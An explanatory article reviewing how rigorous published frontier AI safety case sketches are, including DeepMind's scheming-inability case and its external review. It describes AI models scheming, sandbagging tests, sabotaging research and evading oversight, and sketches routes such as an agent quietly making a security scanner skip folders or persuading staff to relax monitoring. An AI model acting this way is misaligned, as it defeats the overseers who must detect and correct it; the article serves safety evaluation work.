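# Critical assessments of the rigor of published frontier AI safety case sketches

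## What a safety case is, and which frontier AI sketches have been published

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Builders of nuclear plants, aircraft and military equipment have written safety cases for decades, typically before a major decision such as whether to build or license a system. Since 2024, AI developers, government institutes and research groups have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nearly everything they have published is a sketch, an outline in which some claims, evidence or system details are hypothetical or missing. Safety engineers, outside reviewers and alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) have since assessed how well the arguments in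 these sketches would support a real decision.

### Definition and origin

Most of this literature starts from a definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, usually citing the 2007 issue. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case for the safety of a system in one particular use and setting. *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), quotes this definition. Because a safety case covers a specific application and environment, a case that a model is safe for a company's own researchers to use on an isolated network does not show that the same model is safe to sell to the public.

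Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) use the full definition. Other papers shorten it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is "safe enough" in a given operational context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. The shorter versions keep the argument and the setting but omit "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", the standard a reviewer would want to hold a document to.

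Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. According to Buhl and colleagues, developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport had assured safety by following set rules of product design. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave developers no reason to examine the safety of the whole system. A safety case requires the developer to argue that the resulting system is safe, not just list the rules it followed, and reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The method later spread to defence, aerospace, healthcare, autonomous vehicles and high-rise buildings.

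Safety cases have a long record of use outside AI, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work. They also acknowledge that some critics think safety cases create a false sense of assurance, though most practitioners consider them effective.

### Claims, warrants, evidence and defeaters

The example below introduces the vocabulary with a simplified version of the argument about cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). The paper's test tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text.

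- Claim 1: The model cannot give a technical non-expert serious help in attacking critical national infrastructure.
  - Warrant: An attacker has to find a weakness and then exploit it. The two sets of test tasks resemble those steps so closely that a model of no use on the tests would be of no use in an attack.
    - Defeater: The evaluators, under commercial pressure to release the model, picked tasks that it happens to do badly.
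  - Claim 1.1: On the tasks about finding weaknesses, the model's help does not lift a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
    - Evidence: The test scores, and an independent review of how the evaluators ran the tests.
  - Claim 1.2: The same holds for the tasks about exploiting weaknesses.
    - Evidence: The scores and review for that second set.
  - Claim 1.3: The evaluators drew out the model's full ability.
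    - Evidence: Records of the prompts, software tools and extra training they tried, with transcripts of the runs.

A claim is a statement about the world that is either true or false. Claims near the top of the argument tend to be broad and impossible to check directly. Further down, they become specific enough to settle with evidence, such as a test result or an expert's report. The warrant is the stated reason why the lower claims or the evidence justify the claim above them. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.

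If the defeater in the example is true, the test scores and claims 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 still hold, because the model did fail those tasks and the evaluators did try hard to make it succeed. But claim 1 no longer has any support, since failure on hand-picked tasks is weak evidence about real attacks. Safety engineers want the warrant written down because a reader who sees only claims and test scores has no obvious place to raise this objection. Goemans and colleagues suggest answering this defeater by having outsiders validate the choice of tasks.

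They use two main kinds of step between claims. Substitution, as in the example, replaces a claim about one thing (real attacks) with a claim about a similar thing (test tasks), and it works only if the two are similar enough. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and somebody then has to show that the parts cover the whole. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which cover everything by definition. They then divide conventional attacks into a list of combinations of attacker, method and target. Whether that list is complete is a factual question, and a developer could easily get it wrong.

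The example is also an inability argument, an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues gave this type its standard form in March 2024. A red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, works out how users or the AI itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them. The team then designs proxy tasks that are easier to test than the plans themselves, and that a system would have to be able to do to carry out those plans. The developer shows that the system fails the tasks even after training aimed at them, that such training reliably brings out what the system can do, and that the system will stay incapable for as long as it is in use. The red team must also be about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the users and AI systems it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues concede that this last premise could be difficult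 to justify, because no red team is likely to think of every strategy.

Two notations dominate. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) breaks a top-level claim into subclaims and links each to evidence through a stated argument. An assumption behind a step is attached to it as a "side-claim", as the warrant above would be to the step from claim 1 to its subclaims. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses a diagram with six kinds of element: goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications. In GSN, claim 1 would be a goal, the move to its subclaims a strategy, and the test scores solutions. Clymer and colleagues chose GSN, while Goemans and colleagues preferred CAE because newcomers find it simpler. In 2024, AISI was unsure how much of this structure suits AI, and expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, whichever notation was used.

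### The published sketches

Besides inability, the March 2024 framework has three categories of argument. Control arguments rely on the measures around a system. Trustworthiness arguments claim that the system could do great harm but will reliably behave as intended. Deference arguments rely on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to use the four categories in order, starting with inability, as systems grow more powerful. Later publications have roughly followed that order, with most of the early work on inability.

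Buhl and colleagues included a short inability sketch in October 2024 to illustrate the format. They imagined a trillion-parameter model open to anyone with a free account, and argued that it crosses none of a list of capability "red lines". The cyber template followed in November. In the same month, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) addressed a harder threat in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. Scheming is a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, and a scheming model might do badly on a test on purpose. Balesni and colleagues express the risk as the product of the probabilities that the system can scheme, that it will scheme if it can, and that an unacceptable outcome follows if it does. Each of their arguments is meant to show that one of these probabilities is small. For example, a developer might argue that the model cannot reason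 well enough about its own situation to scheme, or that it could scheme but lacks the skill to do serious damage.

Several sketches rest at least partly on control measures, and Korbak and colleagues gave a whole sketch to them in 2025.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) covers models that do have dangerous abilities that people could misuse. It describes a hypothetical developer who pays a red team to get harmful answers out of a protected AI assistant and records how long each success takes. The developer combines those times with estimates of how long a novice attacker, with little experience and less than $30,000, would be willing to keep trying. The developer uses the result to estimate how much harm the assistant would add, compares that estimate with a threshold, and keeps updating it after release. Of all the sketches, this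 one links test results to a quantity of risk most explicitly, although it gives no numerical value for the threshold, T, and its inputs include surveyed expert judgements.

Trustworthiness arguments came later and rely more on unproven assumptions. Anthropic's three sketches concern a model at "ASL-4", a capability level that the company's safety policy had not yet defined. In them, the developer can no longer rule out that the model could sabotage the organisation using it, hide its abilities during testing or corrupt the oversight it takes part in. Anthropic points out that this creates a circular problem, because the model could also sabotage the tests that would normally settle the question. In the first sketch, the developer tries to avoid this problem by looking inside the model for signals associated with deception or harmful planning.

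Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, start from the training method instead. In debate training, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judges, and the systems receive reward accordingly; the designers want honesty to be the winning strategy. The sketch covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might falsify results. Its argument is a chain of four claims:

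1. Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game, a state in which both debaters play their best strategies most of the time.
2. At such an equilibrium the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, written ε′.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from drifting past a limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

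The fourth claim limits the argument to settings where a few bad answers do little damage. According to Buhl and colleagues, this sketch was the first to use theory about training, rather than test results, as its central evidence.

Two documents from 2025 concern real models. In a Google DeepMind paper, Phuong and colleagues argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth and situational awareness it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. The other document is Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4, the subject of a talk by Bowman (2025), *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The 60-page analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Although the talk's title refers to a safety case, Anthropic called the document a risk report, which need not conclude that the system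 is safe.

Work in 2026 has focused more on method. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a library of reusable templates, including one for systems that change after release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan added their own case study to their critique of earlier sketches. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a case for a fictional robotics firm that wants an AI coding agent to write the software for robots that share a workspace with people. Its main aim is to provide a way to check whether the person who signs off on a system understands the argument.

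| Date | Authors | Harm addressed | Top-level claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Clymer and colleagues | Catastrophe from misuse or from AI systems acting on their own | The AI systems and their supporting infrastructure will not cause a catastrophe | Framework with sixteen example arguments |
| October 2024 | Buhl and colleagues | Catastrophe through dangerous capabilities | The chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year | Illustration only; the authors do not claim that it is sound |
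| 2024 | Anthropic | Sabotage by the model | Three claims: the model will not get away with sabotaging the organisation, gaming its tests or undermining oversight | Three hypothetical sketches, none of which fully succeeds in the author's own opinion |
| November 2024 | Balesni and colleagues | Catastrophe through scheming | The system is unlikely to cause catastrophic outcomes through scheming | Sketch; many assumptions not yet met |
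| November 2024 | Goemans and colleagues | Cyberattacks by people using the model | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if released | Template for developers to fill in |
| May 2025 | Buhl and colleagues | Sabotage of AI research by an AI agent | The agent will not, of its own accord, take actions that could lead to egregious harm | Sketch; the authors think a strong argument is not yet possible |
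| May 2025 | Clymer and colleagues | Large-scale misuse by novices | With safeguards, expected harm stays below a threshold T | Worked example with a hypothetical developer |
| 2025 | Phuong and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Severe harm through scheming | Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause it | Case for a real model; its part in the release decision is unclear |
| January 2026 | *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* | Various | Depends on the template | Library of templates |
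| March 2026 | Feakins and colleagues | Deceptive alignment; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The system is acceptably safe in its context | Case study that builds on earlier sketches |
| August 2026 | Barrett and colleagues | Scheming by a coding agent | The system is safe to deploy | Worked case for a fictional firm |

The number of rows overstates how independent the publications are, because several share an author. Joshua Clymer is an author of the March 2024 framework, the scheming sketch and the misuse example. Marie Davidsen Buhl is an author of the October 2024 paper, the cyber template and the debate sketch. Where the sketches agree on how an inability argument should go, they do so partly because the same few people wrote them.

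### Who has assessed them

The critics are few, and some have ties to the work they criticise. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who belong to a doctoral training centre for safe AI at the University of York, judge the sketches by the practices of safety engineering. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that aims to leave no credible doubt that could overturn the conclusion. Bloomfield then joined reviewers from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and the organisation SaferAI to apply the method to Google DeepMind's case, in Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). He has some ties to the sketches, since Goemans and colleagues thank him for feedback and drew on templates he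 had helped write for autonomous vehicles. Alignment researchers have raised different objections. Ryan Greenblatt, whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, doubts that writing safety cases is good for the writers' judgement and would rather see developers collect evidence. The sketches' own authors have often been frank about the weak points. The review of DeepMind's case is the main source for a close reading of a single case by people who did not write it, and it took six people about a day a week for three months. Their only contact with the company was a clarification of the top-level claim before they began and a chance for DeepMind to comment on a draft near the end.

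## How a sketch, a template and a completed safety case differ

Authors in this field use "sketch", "template" and "safety case" loosely, and no standard defines the difference. Five questions distinguish the documents fairly well, each based on something safety engineers expect of a finished case.

1. Do the authors identify the system? They need to name the model, the software around it, the people who will use it and what those people will use it for.
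2. Do they supply the evidence? A list of tests that somebody ought to run does not count, and neither do invented results.
3. Have they resolved or accepted the defeaters? *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that any doubt still open at the end be one whose risk the developer has assessed, communicated and accepted.
4. Does a named person own the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after controls? Feakins and colleagues call this person the "risk owner" or duty holder, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.
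5. Does a decision rest on the document? The decision is usually about release, although OpenAI's safety cases of 2026 concern training.

A completed safety case passes all five tests. A template fails the tests of system and evidence because its authors deliberately leave blanks for a developer to fill in. In a worked example, the authors fill those blanks with an invented developer and invented results so that readers can follow the whole argument. "Sketch" is the loosest term. It covers templates and worked examples, but authors mostly use it for a first attempt to find out whether an argument could work. Some sketches could not name a system because they were about future models. In 2024, for example, AISI planned to sketch cases for models more advanced than any that existed.

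The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues includes a claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of novel cyberattacks. To support it, a developer would need a monitoring programme, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. The template describes these documents, which somebody has yet to write. A worked example would describe the protocol of an imaginary company. In a completed case, the developer would attach its real protocol, show how quickly it can withdraw the model, and name the person who accepts the risk that an attack does damage before the model is withdrawn.

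### Four publications against the tests

None of the four publications in the table passes all five tests, and only the DeepMind case passes any of them even in part.

| Test | Anthropic's sketches | Template by Goemans and colleagues | Misuse example | DeepMind case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System identified | No: an imagined developer and an imagined "ASL-4" model | No: a generic AI system, with the release setting left open | No: a hypothetical developer and its assistant | Partly: real tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a top-level claim about "Model X" |
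| Evidence supplied | No: hypothetical results | No: a list of the kinds of evidence a developer would need | No: hypothetical red-team results | Partly: capability test results, but no assessment of residual risk |
| Defeaters resolved or accepted | No: limitations follow each sketch | No: suggested answers to some, others left for a full case | No: the threshold T has no value, so nobody can tell which doubts matter | No: a list of defeaters, with no reason for accepting them |
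| Named owner of residual risk | No | No | No | None that the reviewers report |
| Decision rests on it | No | No, though the format is meant for release decisions | No: an imagined release | Unclear |

Roger Grosse, who wrote Anthropic's sketches, calls them "not full-fledged safety cases, but sketches of the argument structure". He asks the reader to assume that all the evidence is hypothetical and reflects an optimistic view of how experiments will turn out. He estimates that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages, and adds that "Nothing here constitutes a commitment or a plan." He wrote the sketches to gather feedback and set research priorities, reasoning that a topic that is hard to handle in one of them will probably be hard under any strategy. A sketch can serve these purposes without meeting the standards of a completed safety case.

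Goemans and colleagues call their template a "proof of concept" and write that it "does not guarantee safety", since some of its claims could be false. They doubt that anyone can yet write a comprehensive case for a frontier model, one that covers all its risks over its whole life. They also don't specify how the model is released, although this changes what a developer has to prove. A company cannot recall an open-source model once people have copied it, so a case for such a model needs more foresight about future attacks. They suggest answers to some defeaters, but for others, such as a developer's strong incentive not to withdraw a product from the market, they write only that a comprehensive case should set out the mitigations.

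The misuse example goes further, because its imaginary developer carries the argument through to an estimate of harm. But the estimate isn't based on a real assistant, and without a value for the threshold T, readers can't tell how large an error in the estimate would overturn the conclusion.

DeepMind's case is the hardest of the four to classify. DeepMind ran tests on a real model, and the external reviewers found the case unusually explicit about its argument and some of its own defeaters, compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. But its top-level claim still contains a template's placeholders, "Model X" and "Deployment Y". The reviewers could not tell whether "model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. The deployment is "internal", which might mean Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.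 DeepMind expected its case to hold in the near future despite the defeaters, so the reviewers assumed that it had accepted the remaining risks, but it had not said how large those risks were or why they were acceptable.

The York critics' own case study would not pass as a completed safety case either. Feakins and colleagues offer it as an illustration and leave some details unspecified. One piece of evidence is an "X% decrease" in harmful outputs about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons after the developer filters the training data, and the setting might be critical transport infrastructure or a public service. They use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a symbol for elements that still need a concrete instance, so a reader of the diagram can see where the blanks are.

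### Where the confusion comes from

The published evidence is mixed on whether the DeepMind case was part of a release decision or was research. In June 2025, DeepMind cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its public summary of the model, and reported that an experimental version from March had not reached an alert threshold for dangerous capabilities. In its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, the company says that it releases models externally only after assessing their capabilities against critical levels and finding the result acceptable. Both documents suggest that the case was part of the release decision. But in the same framework, DeepMind describes its critical levels for misalignment as illustrative and its approach to them as exploratory, which suggests that the case was research.

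The reviewers found these sources ambiguous and could not tell whether the case had informed the release. Each reviewer listed purposes DeepMind might have had for the case, and the combined list has fourteen entries, including supporting a deployment decision, building a reusable template and heading off regulation. Even if the case did inform the release, it covers use inside the company, whereas the model card describes a product for the public.

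The style of a sketch can also mislead readers. Much of Anthropic's post is written in the voice of the imaginary developer, who reports results as if the experiments had been done. In one passage, the developer has studied three models built to represent plausible kinds of malign AI and found that warning signals appeared inside them every time they misbehaved. That result, like all the others, is hypothetical. Grosse formats these passages differently from the rest of the post, but the formatting is lost when someone copies a sentence.

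Readers sometimes drop the word "sketch". A link post on the Alignment Forum, *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, warns that the original is "full of disclaimers" but a few lines later calls the sketches "the three safety cases". A commenter on the post kept the distinction, hoping that companies would eventually publish "actual instead of just hypothetical" safety cases.

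Few documents seem to treat a sketch as proof that safety cases for frontier AI exist. The nearest example, a mild one, is AISI's announcement of the cyber template, which four AISI researchers co-wrote. AISI wrote, "Our new template shows that it's possible to write safety cases for current systems", but then called the work a proof of concept and explained that a full case would also have to argue, for example, that the organisation has an appropriate safety culture. The announcement still makes a stronger claim than the paper, where Goemans and colleagues write only that such a case could be viable in principle.

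Policy documents mostly borrow their definition of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda, both rely on the 2024 papers by Clymer, Buhl and their co-authors for theirs. Using this definition does not commit either document to the view that a completed safety case exists.

Commentary on Anthropic has used the term "safety case" more loosely. The published summary of Bowman's talk calls the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4 "the first safety case from a frontier lab" on this kind of misalignment risk. Anthropic itself was more careful, saying it had published sketches of such arguments but had "never prepared a complete affirmative case of this kind". It had committed to writing an "affirmative case" for future models past a certain capability threshold, identifying the most immediate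 risks from misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

### Peer review

Feakins and colleagues observe that none of the work on their list of alignment safety case research had been formally peer reviewed, and they think the field's short timescales are the likely reason. The thirteen entries include sketches, the cyber template, a paper on reporting AI incidents that threaten national security, and the safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Companies do not normally submit their policies to journals, so the lack of peer review is notable for at most eleven entries. The observation dates from March 2026, and any of those eleven could have passed review by October.

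The critics' own publication record is mixed. The York paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but its remark about peer review is in an appendix that appears only in the preprint. The external review of DeepMind's case came out as a preprint in April 2026.

Peer reviewers can judge whether an argument is sound and new, but their review would not settle whether to release a system. That decision also depends on whether the evidence for that particular system exists and whether anyone has accepted the remaining risk.

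### Judging a sketch by the standard of a release decision

The external reviewers say they judged DeepMind's case as a document that supports a deployment decision, not as research, and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Whether that was fair depends on how DeepMind used the document and what kind of fault the reviewers found.

One reasonable objection to these reviews is that a researcher who publishes an outline to learn whether an argument could work has not exposed anyone to a risk, so a risk owner has nothing to accept. Strict reviews may also make developers less willing to publish, which worries the reviewers too. They attribute the gaps they found more to the state of the field than to DeepMind in particular.

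DeepMind cited the case in a model card, next to a statement about whether the model had crossed an alert threshold. Readers would naturally take the case as a reason to think the model safe, whatever DeepMind intended. A developer that wants a document to reassure people should expect them to hold it to the standard for such documents, and a developer with a different aim can say so at the start, as Anthropic and Goemans and colleagues did. On the available evidence, the reviewers' standard seems fair for the DeepMind case, though it would have been unfair for Anthropic's sketches.

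Feakins and colleagues are strict even with sketches because the early papers justify safety cases by their use in other industries, and that justification fails if the papers adopt none of those industries' techniques. They would then prefer a different name for the exercise. Their objection is to the label, so renaming a sketch could resolve it.

Missing parts matter only when somebody relies on the document, but faulty reasoning matters from the start because reasoning is what a sketch offers. If the DeepMind case was only research, the complaints about residual risk are much weaker, but the objection to one of its premises is just as strong. DeepMind assumes that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update disrupted 8.5 million Windows machines. Similarly, it would be unfair to fault Anthropic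 for lacking evidence it never claimed to have, but fair to ask whether that evidence would support the conclusion if it arrived.

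## Unstated and unsupported assumptions

DeepMind explicitly assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but gives little reason to believe it. Its safety case also depends on unstated assumptions, such as how much damage counts as "severe". Readers who doubt a stated assumption can look for evidence about it, and the developer can then supply some or narrow the claim. When an assumption is unstated, two readers can accept the same conclusion without noticing that they understand it quite differently.

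### How the external reviewers worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to look for unstated and unsupported assumptions. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. Some had never worked on safety cases. Reviewers with more experience of AI, capability tests and safety engineering found more problems on this first reading, but the whole team could see that the case was incomplete.

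The team then did about six weeks of structured work. They compared the top-level claim with guidance for such claims from other safety-critical industries, drew a model of the system, and brainstormed ways an AI inside the company could cause severe harm. Two members each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters in every element, and then criticised each other's work. The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails. In these, the team argued that DeepMind has not yet justified its claim that the model cannot cause severe harm, not that such harm will happen.

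The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so they filled many gaps themselves. They wrote their own definition of severe harm and description of the system, though DeepMind may have had better unpublished ones. They say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

### DeepMind's argument, premise by premise

DeepMind's top-level claim is that its model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument for it runs as follows.

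1. To cause severe harm in its deployment, a misaligned model would need two abilities: stealth equal to that of the most capable humans, and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act against the developer's wishes without the overseers noticing. Situational awareness is the ability to learn facts about itself and its surroundings and put them to use.
   - DeepMind defends the requirement for stealth by comparing the model with an employee. People under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so.
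   - It defends the requirement for situational awareness by appealing to expert consensus.
2. The model lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness. DeepMind defends this premise with test results.
3. Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm.

Let H stand for "the model can cause severe harm", S for "it has top human-level stealth" and A for "it has sufficient situational awareness". The argument is then:

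- H → (S ∧ A)
- ¬S ∨ ¬A
- Therefore ¬H

The first premise is that severe harm requires both abilities, and the second is that at least one of them is missing. The argument is valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true.

The reviewers still count the structure as a fault. The guidance they follow on CAE notation, which Bloomfield co-wrote, discourages disjunctive arguments, in which any one of several subclaims is enough. They want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness, for two reasons. A stealthy model with no situational awareness could still do severe damage if somebody put the necessary facts in its prompt. A model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight, or work openly alongside people who approved of what it was doing.

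Both scenarios are reasons to think premise 1 is false, and the reviewers number them under that premise. If either ability alone is enough, premise 1 should read H → (S ∨ A), and DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both abilities (¬S ∧ ¬A). But if premise 1 is true as written, the "or" in premise 2 is not a problem.

Another reason the guidance discourages disjunctions is that a reader often needs both subclaims to be confident enough in the conclusion. DeepMind's case is better on this point than the criticism suggests, because the company tested for both abilities even though its argument required the absence of only one. If each set of tests had a hypothetical 10% chance of wrongly clearing the model, and the errors were independent, the chance of both would be 1%. The errors are probably not independent, since a model that deliberately underperformed could cause both, and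 the reviewers list that doubt against each subclaim.

In a standard inability argument, the developer asks what a system could do if nothing restrained it. DeepMind's premise 1 instead assumes some restraint, because how much stealth a model needs depends on how closely people watch it. A model that is poor at stealth could still cause severe harm in a company that had stopped monitoring it. DeepMind's argument is therefore partly a control argument, and it holds only while oversight is as good as DeepMind expects.

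### What the case leaves unstated

DeepMind's case gives examples of severe harm, such as persuasion and cyber offence, but no threshold. The company's longer 2025 paper on AGI safety describes severe harms as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity". This description excludes a self-driving car crash and includes the permanent destruction of humanity, and the paper leaves society to judge everything in between. The reviewers reply that, until society decides, a developer who relies on the term has to say what it covers.

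For their own work, they defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion of economic damage, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They drew on a risk scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority and on New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI. The threshold matters a lot to DeepMind's argument, which assumes that ordinary oversight stops employees from causing severe harm. That premise is quite plausible if severe harm means lasting damage to humanity, but obviously false if it means a loss of $10 million.

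The reviewers modeled a realistic internal deployment as eleven components in four layers: the people who set tasks and approve work; the software that assembles prompts, stores memory and directs the agent; the language model itself; and the controls and tools through which it acts. DeepMind's tests, they say, mainly cover the language model. The other parts could supply some of what the model lacks. A prompt may contain details of the company's network that the model would otherwise have to discover, and stored memory can add to them from one session to the next. The agent software can string together file reads and configuration changes that look innocent one at a time. The reviewers mistakenly write that DeepMind requires both stealth and situational awareness at top human level, when its case requires only basic situational awareness. Their point still holds for stealth, where the bar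 is high, but it is weaker for situational awareness, because there was less of a gap for the surrounding software to fill.

*Internal deployment.* The case does not specify whether "internal" means DeepMind or all of Google, which teams may use the model, for what tasks, with how much autonomy, or how many copies will run at once. If Google's product teams use it, the model might write code for Chrome or Android, which the reviewers say have 3.8 billion users each. Even if only DeepMind uses it, the risk depends on how well DeepMind separates its systems from the rest of Google's. These details also affect the comparison with employees, because a level of review adequate for a researcher's private script would be reckless for a browser update.

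DeepMind said its safety case would stay valid for "immediate successors" within four months, but it tied that period to no measurable condition. During those months, the company would be trying to improve several of the abilities that the case relies on the AI lacking. Planning, working out what other people believe, and understanding its own circumstances make an AI more useful to customers, but also better at stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to name the observations that would end the case's validity.

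*Harm without scheming.* Most of DeepMind's text concerns severe harm "via scheming", but the top-level claim in its diagram omits those words. The reviewers understand that DeepMind omitted them deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This may be the most important unstated assumption, because premise 1 is about covert action and does little to rule out harm that nobody intended.

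The reviewers describe a hypothetical engineer who uses an AI coding assistant on systems close to live services. The assistant changes some settings and submits them with a plausible summary. Automated checks pass, a colleague approves the change, and under normal variation in traffic the new settings cause a chain of failures at Google Cloud's business customers. The assistant needs neither stealth nor situational awareness to cause this harm. The reviewers call the scenario moderately plausible without extra safeguards. DeepMind could answer the objection by restoring "via scheming" to the claim, as the reviewers recommend, but the narrower claim would offer less reassurance.

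### Premises with little support

DeepMind describes its evidence that severe harm requires situational awareness as "expert consensus" and cites two works, a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra and a 2024 paper by Richard Ngo and two colleagues. As the reviewers read them, Cotra's essay supports the view that a model needs some situational awareness to scheme deliberately but doesn't establish how much, and Ngo and his colleagues also describe failures that require no situational awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in the way its developers reward it. DeepMind cites three more papers on what level of situational awareness is dangerous. Two mainly measure situational awareness, and none establishes that level.

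How much this matters depends on which claim DeepMind is defending. Scheming requires some situational awareness almost by definition, since a model can hardly deceive its overseers on purpose without some idea that it has overseers. It is less certain that scheming requires as much as DeepMind calls "basic". If it requires more, the argument is merely cautious, but if it requires less, a model could fail every test of basic situational awareness and still be able to scheme.

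The premise about human oversight has less support. DeepMind's diagram bases the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" on "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers looked for these and found neither. The closest they found was a short paragraph saying that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company. This is weaker than the claim in the diagram, which makes no exception for skilled employees. It is also narrower, because a company can suffer or cause severe harm without anyone trying to sabotage it.

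The reviewers break the comparison with employees into three assumptions:

- Ordinary oversight in organisations has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders.
- Companies will oversee AI agents at least as closely as they oversee people.
- AI agents resemble people in the respects that make oversight work.

DeepMind itself raised doubts about the second and third. Developers might trust an AI more than a person, or save money by watching it less. AI agents work faster than people and may have more opportunities to do harm, and one with superhuman coding ability could write code that the people checking it don't understand. The reviewers give the example of a model that helps maintain the company's own security tools. It could add a search pattern that makes a scanner skip certain folders. The change is tiny, and someone who has many AI-written changes to check and has come to trust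 them may well approve it. The reviewers rate the plausibility of this route to harm as only low to moderate, though rising, and it would probably take a later model to exploit the gap.

The reviewers list twenty defeaters and credit DeepMind with having noticed ten of them. DeepMind had noticed five of the six that concern the comparison with employees, but missed that it had given no evidence that the oversight works. So DeepMind was fairly open about how the premise might fail, but gave very little reason to think the premise holds.

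### Testing the counter-examples

The reviewers dispute the first of the three assumptions with historical examples. The "especially clear cases" they cite are the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 and Knight Capital's trading losses of 1 August 2012. They argue that in both, one bad change got through ordinary controls into a powerful system without anyone needing exceptional stealth.

The reviewers count an economic loss as severe if it reaches $1 billion. The CrowdStrike outage meets that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Knight Capital, a US stock trading company, lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy after it released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). That loss is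 less than half the threshold, so by the reviewers' own definition, Knight Capital is not an example of people causing severe harm under ordinary oversight.

Whether Knight's oversight was ordinary is also debatable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (2013) said in a press release that the firm lacked adequate safeguards on its market access and had not adequately reviewed how well its controls worked. The financial newspaper Investment Executive reported a further finding, that Knight failed to act on automated email alerts about the faulty code before the market opened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. DeepMind's premise refers to "default" oversight, and the default at a real firm may well be a set of controls that a regulator would later call inadequate. DeepMind could reply that it meant competent oversight, which Knight did not have, but the case gives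 no description of DeepMind's own controls that would show they are better.

A more serious problem for the reviewers is that both incidents were accidents. DeepMind's premise, taken literally, is that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. CrowdStrike's staff did, so the literal premise is false. But the argument requires only the narrower claim that a person *trying* to cause severe harm would need exceptional stealth to get away with it. Accidents are indirect evidence about that claim, because an employee who makes an honest mistake has nothing to hide and behaves normally beforehand, whereas a saboteur has to plan the damage and may be noticed while planning it.

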